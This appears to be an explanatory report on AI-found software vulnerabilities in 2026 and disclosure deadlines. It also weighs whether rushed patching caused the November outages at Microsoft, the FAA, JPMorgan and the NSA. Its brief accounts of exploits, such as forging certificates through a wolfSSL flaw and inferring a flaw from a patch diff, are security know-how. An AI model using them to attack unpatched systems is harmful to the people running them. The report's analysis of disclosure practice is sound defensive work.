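# AI-found software vulnerabilities and the strain of fixing them in late 2026

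## How software flaws are found, recorded and fixed

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a run of outages hit large American organisations. Microsoft 365 failed on the Thursday, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide on the Friday. By the following Tuesday, JPMorgan Chase, the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) and several Apple services had also had trouble. By 18 November the Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, had reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA were blaming hurried software fixes in private talks with members of Congress. According to their reported account, AI models had found flaws in their systems, and the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed those systems. Stanciuc (2026) relayed the story in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* without independently verifying it.

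This account combines the claim that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them with the claim that the rush to fix them caused these outages. Either could be true without the other, because a backlog of unfixed flaws doesn't break anything by itself, and a single bad update can take down a network even when few updates are being made. People close to the events disagree about what caused the outages. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reported that the research chief of Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports, saw "a bit of a coincidence", while Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later blamed real-time security patching for the banks' glitches, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. But the software engineer Hochstein (2026), in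 *Incidents in the news*, reviewed nine outages from that week and found explicit reporting of patching work only for the NSA's.

### From discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not allow. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps to handle reports of such flaws. Its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* follows a flaw through discovery, reporting, validation, remedy, publication and deployment, which means installing the remedy on working systems. CERT/CC calls whoever makes the software the "vendor" and whoever runs it the "deployer", and the two are usually different parties.

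wolfSSL makes a convenient example. It is an open-source library that handles encryption in billions of devices, and part of its job is to check certificates, the digital documents by which a website proves its identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit, a working method of attack. With that exploit an attacker could forge certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to a visitor.

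Finding software flaws used to be slow. Specialists read code or fed a program malformed input until it crashed, and many flaws went undetected. eWeek's *'Patch Wave' Warning* (2026) mentions one in the operating system OpenBSD that Mythos found after 27 years. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) reports that even Project Zero, Google's team of full-time flaw hunters, used to find only a few vulnerabilities a year in targets where it now finds several a week.

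The finder then writes privately to the vendor or, for open-source software, to the maintainer, who looks after the code and is often unpaid. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret for a fixed period and then publishes it, normally whether or not a fix exists. This deadline gives the vendor a reason to act. From 2021 Project Zero allowed 90 days for the fix and 30 more for users to install it. Anthropic had a similar limit of 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one came sooner. For a flaw that attackers were already using, its limit was seven days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that some serious flaws had passed the 90 days without publication, and gives their maintainers 30 more days.

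The next step is triage, which means working out whether the reported flaw is real, how serious it is and what to fix first. The vendor or maintainer does this, but a careful finder does much of it beforehand. For one flaw in the Firefox browser, an Anthropic researcher reproduced the fault on a separate virtual machine and two colleagues confirmed it before the team filed a report with a proposed patch. Triage never had a standard length, and it counted toward the same 90 days the vendor had for everything else.

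A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Someone who knows the code has to find the root cause, fix it without breaking anything else, and often repeat the fix in older versions that customers still run. Vendors had up to 90 days to do this and often wanted the full period. In May 2026 Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. That average understates the time needed because it can only include flaws that already have a patch, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported.

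Around the time of the patch, the flaw usually gets a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The wolfSSL flaw became CVE-2026-5194. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish the records, ideally as part of the first public disclosure. Many of these organisations are software makers cataloguing flaws in their own products. With the number, a bank, its suppliers and a government agency can be sure they are all talking about the same flaw.

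CVE numbers are a poor way to count flaws. Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its models (2026) includes two numbers, CVE-2026-40033 and CVE-2026-44421, for one finding in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Other flaws never get a number, because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing a notice.

### What happens once a patch is public

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that fixes it. In another FreeRDP flaw listed in the ledger, the program copied clipboard data without checking whether it would fit in the memory receiving it. The obvious fix is to add a size check. Anyone who compares the old code with the new will see that check and can infer that unpatched copies still overflow when they receive too much data. The comparison is easy for open-source software because the code is public. For closed software, attackers have to take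 apart the compiled versions from before and after the update, and the skill and time this required used to give users some protection.

Finders therefore held back the technical details for a while even after the fix was out. When Anthropic described the wolfSSL flaw in May, a patch was available, but the full analysis had not yet been published. Silvanovich now considers this kind of delay pointless, because language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. She treats the time between patch and exploit as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model of how attackers behave. If she is right, users are at risk from the minute a patch is released until they install it, a period security people call the "patch gap".

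For open-source software the gap can have an extra stage, because a fix in the original project has to be added to other products that use the code before it reaches their users. In April 2026 the security firm Theori used its own AI tool to find a flaw in the cryptographic code of Linux in about an hour. The flaw, which Theori named Copy Fail, gave an attacker full control of every major Linux distribution shipped since 2017. A fix existed, eWeek reported, but details of the exploit became public before all the distributions had issued the fix, so some users could not have patched in time.

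Organisations have good reasons to wait before installing a patch. A vendor can test it against common set-ups, but not against a particular bank's mix of new software, old software and programs its staff wrote twenty years ago. So a cautious organisation first installs the patch on a copy of its system and runs ordinary work through it. It then updates a few live machines, watches them, and keeps a way to restore the old version. Microsoft's Patch Tuesday, the release of security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, suits this routine because administrators know when to expect the patches.

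Installation often ends with a restart, because a running program keeps using the old code in memory. Someone must either accept a short interruption, typically at night, or move the work to other machines first. The disclosure conventions allowed a total of 30 to 45 days for testing, installing and restarting.

Emergency patches shorten that period. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told Reuters that they go into core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle", and change components on which everything else depends (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys argues that, for the first time, the risk of not patching outweighs the risk that a patch brings down a working service (The Stack, *Security teams are feeling the pressure of AI-powered bug disclosure*).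 Both men work for companies that sell security products, and neither offers a measurement. Their claims are compatible, since patching in a hurry may be the right choice even though it breaks things.

A deployer does not have to treat every flaw as urgent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets patching rules for civilian federal agencies, keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. The security firm VulnCheck keeps another. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 1,363 known exploited vulnerabilities among the 100,000 that became public in 2026, according to The Straits Times. These lists help people decide what to patch first, but they cannot help the earliest victims because a flaw is listed only after somebody has confirmed an attack.

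### Which steps AI has made cheap

AI has reduced the work of finding flaws the most, and it has also made exploits easier to write. While researchers were checking and filing one Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

Drafting a patch has become easier as well. Many of the organisations with early access to Mythos use it to write fixes and to check software before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Someone still has to accept each draft. Anthropic says that its customers used a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to these businesses fixing their own code. Open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a disclosure process. The comparison suggests that much of the delay occurs when the person who finds a flaw hands it over to the person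 responsible for the code, and that better AI-written patches will only partly reduce that delay.

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and its ledger gives a rough picture of the backlog. By 2 November 2026 the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, well over half of them without outside review, and had patched 629. At least 28,000 candidates had neither been reviewed by an outside firm nor reached a maintainer.

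These figures deserve some suspicion because they are a company's claims about its own product. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. The ledger answers part of the complaint, because Anthropic posts a cryptographic fingerprint of the details of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it did not change them. The low number of patches is harder to interpret, because some reports were only days old when the patches were counted, some were probably mistaken, and a patch takes time even when nobody is overloaded. Still, maintainers have told Anthropic that they are short of capacity, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly.

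As more flaws are found, the smaller tasks that people handle also multiply. Project Zero used to exchange several messages with a vendor about each flaw to agree on whether it was fixed. Silvanovich writes that this negotiation is "quickly becoming unmanageable", and under her team's new policy, whether a flaw is considered fixed no longer affects when it becomes public.

Anthropic explains that the old deadlines assumed fixes moved at human speed and a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw soon. A flaw found by one model is now increasingly likely to be found by another, so 90 days of secrecy is hard to count on. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* therefore sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Project Zero will reach 30 days in 2028. The shorter deadlines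 put pressure on vendors first, but they also mean that deployers receive patches sooner and in greater numbers. Deployers still have to test the patches on their own systems and choose a time to restart.

### From Mythos to the November outages

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) collects the names people coined for the flood of flaws during 2026 and is the source of many of the dates below.

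- April: Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.
- 7 April: the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos and models like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).
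- Early May: the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".
- 22 May: Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.
- 9 June: Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as TechInformed's *Anthropic’s Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test* records.
- 14 July: Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws in one Patch Tuesday, a record at the time.
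- Mid-July: the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-related security problems, which The Stack says met heavy scepticism.
- October: Microsoft's monthly release set a new record of about 1,400 fixes.
- 14 October: CNBC reported that Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.
- 23 October: CNBC described a global scramble over critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.
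- 12 November: Microsoft 365 failed, the first of the run of outages.
- 13 November: the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025.
- 17 November: the New York Times reported a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that most large companies use, on the same day that the NSA and Apple had their outages.

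## What was reported in November 2026, and on whose word

Americans of very different politics were already demanding an explanation by the time the NSA and Apple had outages on 17 November. Jeff Stein of The Washington Sun offered one in an article headlined "Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages". Much of the later coverage repeats his article, so its reliability depends largely on who told him and how they knew.

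### The Washington Sun report

Stein's three unnamed sources were "familiar with the private conversations" between members of Congress and the people blaming the patches, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). That is a loose standard, covering both people who were in the room and people who heard about the conversations afterwards. The only unnamed person the excerpt quotes directly is a congressional official "briefed on the matter", who described organisations pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". Stanciuc adds that, according to Stein, banks and agencies felt they had to close the gaps fast because they knew attackers had similar AI tools.

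The information presumably passed from engineers to executives or agency officials, then to lawmakers or their staff, one of whom told Stein. It could have changed along the way without anyone lying.

An engineer looking into an outage can know which machine failed, what somebody had changed on it, and whether the change closed a security flaw or did something else, such as adding capacity. An executive usually gets a sentence or two of explanation. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), citing CNBC's reporting, says that about 4,000 employees and contractors at Bank of America were working on flaws that Claude Mythos had exposed. In a company like that, an executive could easily take almost any change to be part of "the patching". There was also very little time to check, since JPMorgan Chase's trouble came on Monday, the NSA's on Tuesday, and Stein's article was out by Wednesday.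 Whatever the engineers had told executives by then may have been a first guess.

Executives also have an interest in how the outages are explained. An outage caused by closing security holes too eagerly is easier to explain to Congress than one caused by neglect. A bigger problem is that the bankers and the NSA know their own systems, but neither runs Microsoft 365, the air traffic network or Apple Pay. Yet Stein presents their account as an explanation of "this week's widespread tech outages" in general. They may have speculated about other organizations' failures, or they may have spoken only of their own and someone who relayed the account widened the claim.

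The congressional official's words are similarly loose. "They're trying to push through a lot of patches" describes a situation but does not establish what went wrong at JPMorgan on Monday, and "the system" could be anyone's. The story's causal claim, that the fixes "temporarily overwhelmed the systems", appears without quotation marks in both Stanciuc's article and *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026). It is a journalist's paraphrase of three people's accounts of what others had said.

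The story lost more detail on its way to readers. "AI-driven patches" can mean patches for flaws that AI found, which is what Stein described, or patches that AI wrote. Ten minutes after Slashdot posted its excerpt, a commenter suspected that the patches were "AI-generated." Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, presented a second-hand account of private talks as an admission and replaced the three people who had told Stein about the talks with "Wall Street and National Security Agency sources."

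None of these retellings adds a witness. Somebody who met the claim on five websites that Wednesday had still met one report.

### What other newsrooms found

According to Stanciuc, Robert McMillan of The Wall Street Journal found from the affected organisations' statements that none called its outage an attack and most blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. His claim is weaker than Stein's but safer, because an upgrade may have nothing to do with security.

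A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times opened by saying that the causes remained unclear, then called rapid patching a likely major factor, citing cybersecurity experts and US officials. The headline included "likely" but not "unclear". The experts quoted were reasoning from general knowledge. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who now works at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that AI helps companies find ten times more vulnerabilities and that "when patching at scale, some can cause problems". This is surely right, but it doesn't show that a patch was involved in any of these outages.

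An unnamed source inside a major bank described to Reuters a rush to deal with a wave of recent patches. This person was talking about their own employer, so they are a better witness than someone familiar with a conversation. But they were describing the workload, and Reuters doesn't quote them on the cause of the outage. Reuters also reported that banking executives said they were rushing to fix patches "after" the week's outage. If that order is right, some of the rush came after the outage and so can't have caused it.

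A New York Times story made a similar suggestion. According to the summary above it in The Irish Times, the rush to patch flaws exposed by AI "may explain" the failures (*Rubio says US not 'under systemic attack' after series of tech outages*, 2026).

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team gave Forlini, writing for Fortune, new information: botched patches were linked to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages". This is probably the best corroboration Stein's report received that week. It comes from an identifiable office, and it covers the banks and the NSA but not Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or Apple, so it stays within what Stein's bankers and officials could have known. But Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which makes him someone the NSA would brief, and his spokesperson may have been passing on the same conversations that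 Stein's sources described. If so, the remark is good evidence that the conversations took place but adds little about what broke the systems.

*‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), also in Fortune, covers a long post by the cybersecurity commentator Nicole Perlroth. Perlroth expects a "vulnpocalypse", but she wrote that what she was hearing did not contradict the official line that most of the breakage came from "screwy updates". Lichtenberg's own reading was that most of it happened while someone was changing or fixing something, and the public statements support that much. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, went further and wrote on X that "some" of the outages resulted from a "deluge of patches". Forlini, who quotes him, does not say which outages he meant or how he knew.

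The day's boldest headline, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, ran in the trade publication CyberScoop. The article itself (Starks, 2026) is more cautious, describing a "growing sense" that such patching was a contributing factor. Even that overstates what some of his sources said. Starks counts Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, among those who partly blame the rise in AI-found flaws, but quotes him saying only that faster discovery and patching could possibly "cause more frequent outages".

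### What officials said under their own names

Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters in Manila, while travelling with President Trump, that there was "zero evidence" that the incidents were related to each other or that hackers, criminals or another state were behind them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Rubio says no evidence recent tech outages are linked or 'nefarious'* (2026). He also said that patching can create "short-term disruption". Reuters quotes the end of that sentence as "in the way the system works", and Lichtenberg quotes it as "in the way your system works". Either wording commits Rubio to very little, since patches do sometimes interrupt a service and he does not tie the remark to a particular outage in either report. He declined to speculate when reporters asked about the role of AI, according to Nava's *Rubio insists ‘zero evidence’ that widespread US tech outages,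 cyberattacks are linked* (2026).

Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told CNBC that people were "pushing new technology on top of really old computer systems" and that this "just seems to overwhelm the system". Stein quoted the remark, but it is weak support for the congressional official's account, even though the two sound alike. "New technology" could mean a patch, a router or an AI tool, and "seems" suggests that Mullin was guessing. He was firmer that there had been no attack, but reports differ on how firm. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as having "complete certainty", and Tangermann "98 percent certainty".

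Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, came closer to Stein's account than any other official. *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he said in a Fox Business Network interview that the government blamed the outages on security upgrades that had taken longer than planned or hit unexpected hiccups. But "security upgrades" is the reporters' paraphrase. Clayton may have said only "upgrades", and the reporters could easily have added "security" because the interview was about cyberattacks.

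Clayton, Mullin and FBI deputy director Christopher Raia testified to the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, summarises their position as "routine maintenance and patching rather than cyberattacks". Starks noted that the witnesses repeatedly cited patching as a cause of the outages but did not specify that AI had found the flaws. Clayton attributed the rising rate of patching and upgrading to "advancements in compute, and in applications", which may be an indirect reference to AI or may just refer to general changes in computing.

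The claim about AI came from Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026), issued on 17 November, in which he acknowledged public concern about outages affecting banks, technology companies and government systems. He argued, as Starks quotes him, that AI was exposing vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and putting organisations under pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once". He called this assessment preliminary. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that his statement identified no individual system, disclosed no technical findings and did not establish a common cause. Warner also promoted his own AI safety bill, and his explanation of the outages supports the case for it.

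The administration's witnesses vouched for the patching but not for AI's involvement. Warner vouched for both but did not identify a particular outage under his own name, though his spokesperson was more specific.

At the hearing Clayton called the incidents "unrelated", and Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, answered that they "are not coincidences" because everyone is "frantically patching systems". The two men may have understood "unrelated" differently. Clayton's denial rules out a common attacker or a chain reaction, but it is compatible with a common pressure to patch. Rubio's version is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because he also said that the outages were "different in their causation". To support Walkinshaw's explanation, somebody would have to show that each organisation was installing security fixes when its system failed.

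### The fact-check

The fact-checking site Crosscheck checked Stein's report the day after the NSA outage, in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026). It rated as "misleading" the claim that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches overwhelmed systems and caused the outages. It rated two implied claims as "unproven": that the outages came from a new systemic risk, and that officials were more candid in private than in public. It said the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA "contradict" Stein's account.

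This is mostly right for the FAA. The agency traced its trouble to a flood of data on its telecommunications network, and IANS reports that a contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two suspected sites. Replacing a router is ordinary equipment work, though it could be done for security reasons. The FAA's investigation was still open, but nothing in its account points to a flaw that AI had found. Stein's story relied on bankers and the NSA, who were never in a position to explain the FAA's network, so the FAA's explanation weakens the story's broad scope more than its central claim.

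The NSA's explanation, "scheduled routine maintenance", doesn't contradict Stein, because organisations install patches during scheduled maintenance. "Routine" suggests something calmer than a panicked rush, but an unusually large batch of patches installed in the usual maintenance slot would fit both accounts.

JPMorgan's explanation is harder to interpret. The bank blamed "a software bug" and said the problem was "not cyber-related". A bug can arrive in a patch or sit in old code until something triggers it. "Not cyber-related" probably meant that nobody had attacked the bank. Taken literally, it would rule out any security work and contradict Stein, but companies don't usually choose such phrases with security patches in mind. The same is true of "upgrade", "update" and "technical issue", the other explanations given that week. These terms are all compatible with a security patch but aren't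 evidence of one.

Another problem with the "misleading" verdict is that the first claim is partly about what people said in private, and an organisation's public statement can't show what it told a lawmaker. JPMorgan could have told the public about a bug and Congress about a patch, and both could be true of the same code. "Unproven" would have been a fairer rating for this claim as well. Crosscheck's case about candour is stronger. Ibbetson contrasted the administration's public denials with what bankers and spies were saying "behind closed doors", but Clayton had already blamed upgrades on television, and by Wednesday he and Mullin were blaming patching in an open hearing. The public and private accounts were therefore closer than that contrast suggests.

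### The suggestion of a coordinated attack

Some people thought the discussion of patches was a cover story. Laura Loomer, a right-wing commentator close to Trump's movement, wrote that "this is very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and that the country's leaders were lying about it. Price and Cooper note that she presented no evidence. Other conservatives complained that the government was telling them too little. Fortune ran a headline on 17 November, the day before it published Forlini's article, that described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI".

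The evidence against an attack is better than the evidence for any particular alternative. Every affected organisation that explained its outage gave an innocent cause. More tellingly, people who were otherwise at odds agreed in denying an attack. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections and were attacking the administration over the outages, and Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, wanted officials to come to Congress and "explain themselves". An undisclosed foreign attack would have strengthened their criticism. Yet Warner, who sits on the committee most likely to hear of one, said on 17 November that there was no indication of it. Two days later he still said there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack" (Thompson 2026, *Warner on recent tech outages*). Warner and the administration presumably rely on much the same intelligence, so their opinions are not fully independent,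 and a week is a short time to rule out a careful intruder, but nobody had put forward any evidence of an attack.

The attack theory also helps explain why people were so receptive to the patching story. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Stein that there was "some sense in which this is reassuring", since it meant there was no attack. Officials could use the story to calm people, and security companies could use it to sell products. It also made bankers look diligent and gave critics of the AI industry a new example. The story may still be true, but because it suits nearly everyone who repeats it, the number of people repeating it is weak evidence that it is.

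### What came later

The most useful later statement came from Brian Moynihan, who runs Bank of America and said under his own name part of what Stein's unnamed sources had said about patching. His statement makes it hard to doubt that senior bankers believed this explanation. But Price and Cooper trace the central failure, which affected several banks and the payment service Zelle, to a technical problem at JPMorgan, and Moynihan may have had no more direct knowledge of JPMorgan's software than anyone in Congress.

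The outages had also come up in hearings on other subjects. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, testified to two House Oversight subcommittees about AI and cyber risk. The institute's summary of Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, as it stood on 2 December, mentions three recent cyber incidents and one recent technology outage as examples of the challenges facing the field. It does not establish what caused them, so it neither confirms nor corrects Stein's report.

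Testimony like this is evidence of what people in a position to know were telling each other. By early December it was reasonable to accept that some bankers blamed security patching for their outages, and likely that the NSA had said something similar to Congress. An investigator could also use the testimony to decide where to look first. But it can't show that the bankers or the NSA were right. Stein's account of any one outage is true only if someone installed a security fix before the failure, the fix triggered the failure, an AI model found the flaw, and haste cut the testing short. His sources combined these claims in a single sentence and gave no details for any of them, so separating them would take the engineers who have the change logs.

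## What caused each outage, according to the incident reports

Microsoft came closest to publishing a record that could establish what caused an outage. It issued a preliminary post-incident report on 15 November 2026 and a final one five days later. The FAA and its network contractor gave their explanations in stages until the beginning of December, while JPMorgan Chase and the NSA each gave little more than a phrase of explanation.

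An outage is a confirmed case of patching trouble if the organisation, or someone with access to its records, says a security patch triggered it. It is a possible case if the official explanation is broad enough to include a patch and some testimony points to one. A specific official explanation that describes another cause does not support the patching theory, although an unmentioned patch may still have contributed.

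### Microsoft 365

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, late morning in New York, to 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises the final report. It was shorter for some customers. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reported nearly 18 hours of trouble with his own email. The outage reached 74 countries, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. It affected Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook email, the most.

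Microsoft's explanation changed as its engineers learned more. On 13 November the company linked the outage to an earlier network capacity upgrade whose effects surfaced after a recent network change, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft 365 Recovery Continues as Company Monitors Email Backlog* (2026). In its preliminary report two days later, Microsoft blamed a software update from July. In the final report, Microsoft (2026) calls the fault a "latent Windows defect", meaning one that did no harm until particular conditions triggered it.

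The defect was in the gateway servers that customers' connections pass through to reach Exchange Online and many other services. In July, Microsoft changed the software on these servers to fix what the preliminary report calls a previous issue, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes the change as a Windows fix only for the gateways. Microsoft rolled the change out worldwide over several weeks, and it ran without trouble for more than three months.

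The eventual failure was "lock contention". Programs that share data use a lock so that only one task can change the data at a time while the others wait. If too many tasks need the same lock, the queue grows until the machine stops responding. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can be waiting. Microsoft usually tests updates on its older, weaker machines because it expects those to fail first, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story. This defect did more damage on the newer, stronger machines.

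Three conditions then coincided. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was already out of service. Just after 8 p.m. New York time on 11 November, an automatic system responded to a problem with Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, by moving Teams traffic onto the gateways that Exchange Online uses. A few servers began to fail overnight. About 15 hours after the move, North American traffic was reaching its daily peak. The final report says that these conditions were within normal limits, even in combination, and would not have caused any disruption without the defect.

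Automatic rerouting then spread the failure around the world. When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic systems sent its users to servers that still worked, which made those servers more likely to fail too. If the load spreads evenly, losing 14% of the servers gives each of the others about 16% more work. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, enough for an even spread to give the rest more than five times their normal load. Microsoft keeps its regions partly separate to contain this kind of failure, but the separation didn't work. The preliminary report attributes this to "a separate issue" that it doesn't explain.

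The engineers took about three hours from the first alert to establish that traffic had not grown and that the missing servers were the problem. Restarting the servers helped little, because waiting traffic overloaded each one as it came back. Removing recent updates had no effect. At 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the alert, Microsoft began rolling out a fix that restored the earlier working code. It brought the servers back in batches.

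That first attempt to remove updates didn't help, which is the best evidence that a November patch didn't cause the outage. If Microsoft had installed a bad security patch that week, removing it should have helped. The backlog was overwhelming servers whatever code they ran, so it might have hidden the benefit for a while, but the servers recovered only after the engineers undid the July change.

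#### Was any of it security work?

It is harder to tell whether the July change was itself a security patch, because a "previous issue" could be a vulnerability, a crash or a slow connection. Microsoft fixed a then-record number of flaws on July's Patch Tuesday, but the defect probably did not come with the fixes that its customers installed that month. According to the final report, the defect belonged to a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from the standard Windows deployment.

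Two other details suggest that the change wasn't a security fix. Microsoft's first explanation mentioned a capacity upgrade, and if that was the July change, its purpose was to handle more traffic. Microsoft also ended the outage by undoing the change, which would have reopened any vulnerability the change had closed on its internet-facing servers. This is only a hint, because Microsoft might have accepted that risk with most of its email service down, or blocked the flaw some other way. Microsoft's silence doesn't settle the question either, since a company has good reason to say little about flaws in its own cloud.

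Even if the July change was a patch, it is weak evidence of a panicked rush. Microsoft installed it over weeks and watched for problems. Its tests missed the defect because they used the wrong hardware and unrealistic traffic, and nothing in its account suggests that hurry caused those flaws in testing.

Patching is a slightly more plausible explanation for the missing capacity. The preliminary report attributed it to "an unrelated issue from the previous day", and the final report to planned maintenance. Maintenance that overran or went wrong would fit both descriptions. The previous day was 11 November, and that month's Patch Tuesday fell on the 10th, so Microsoft may have taken servers out of service to install security updates. But Microsoft does maintenance all year, and the final report's summary does not say what this work was for. If the work was patching, it contributed one of three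 ordinary conditions that exposed an old fault, which is a much smaller role than the congressional official described to The Washington Sun.

This account comes entirely from Microsoft, and outsiders can't check it against the company's logs. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Microsoft's workplace software, posted a shorter version on X. The explanation is credible because it is embarrassing: Microsoft admits that it installed a faulty change, tested it on unsuitable machines and left it running for months. The company would have looked better if it could have said it was hurrying to protect its customers.

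### The air traffic network

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres, which mainly handle aircraft at high altitude. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, announced a nationwide ground stop, which keeps departing aircraft at their airports. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to the agency's account in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) calls it the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

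Reports differ widely on the number of cancelled flights. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, cites the FAA for more than 12,000 on the Friday. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, gives nearly 10,000 for the ground stop and its aftermath, and Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, gives nearly 20,000. Some counts probably cover more days than others, but that can't fully explain the differences, because Burke's figure includes the aftermath and is still lower than the FAA's for Friday alone. The FAA's figure at least has a known source, but it is high for a stop that began in mid-afternoon and may include weekend cancellations.

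The FAA first blamed a flood of data on the network that carries controllers' radio conversations and radar information. The agency counted 200 to 250 connection attempts a second and said the surge may have overwhelmed old equipment, though a busy website handles far more. The suspected sources were a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor, L3Harris, had been installing the new router (a device that directs data across a network) in El Dorado.

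The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked the traffic from both sites, which is good evidence that the flood came from at least one of them. The FAA then turned off the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Richardson reports that the agency also stopped installing new ones.

Two weeks later, on 30 November, L3Harris gave the first public explanation of why one router could do this. It said that two types of router in the network were incompatible, and that a recent switch of one telecom circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The combination produced a "flooding" of messages. L3Harris said it had taken immediate steps to prevent a repeat and had asked the router's manufacturer for a permanent software fix.

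The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a House panel a different account the next day, blaming a bad installation of the new router combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Inquisitr reports that the device was installed on the day of the outage despite the problem with the line, and that Bedford was surprised that work at one remote site could overwhelm the whole network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied a device that L3Harris had installed, said that the device had worked exactly as configured and that the company does not make the router that needs the software change.

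Each party gave an explanation that favored itself. L3Harris, which had installed the equipment, stressed an incompatibility that years of testing had missed. Bedford stressed the contractor's installation, and the supplier stressed that its device had not failed. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that there was no final determination yet, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

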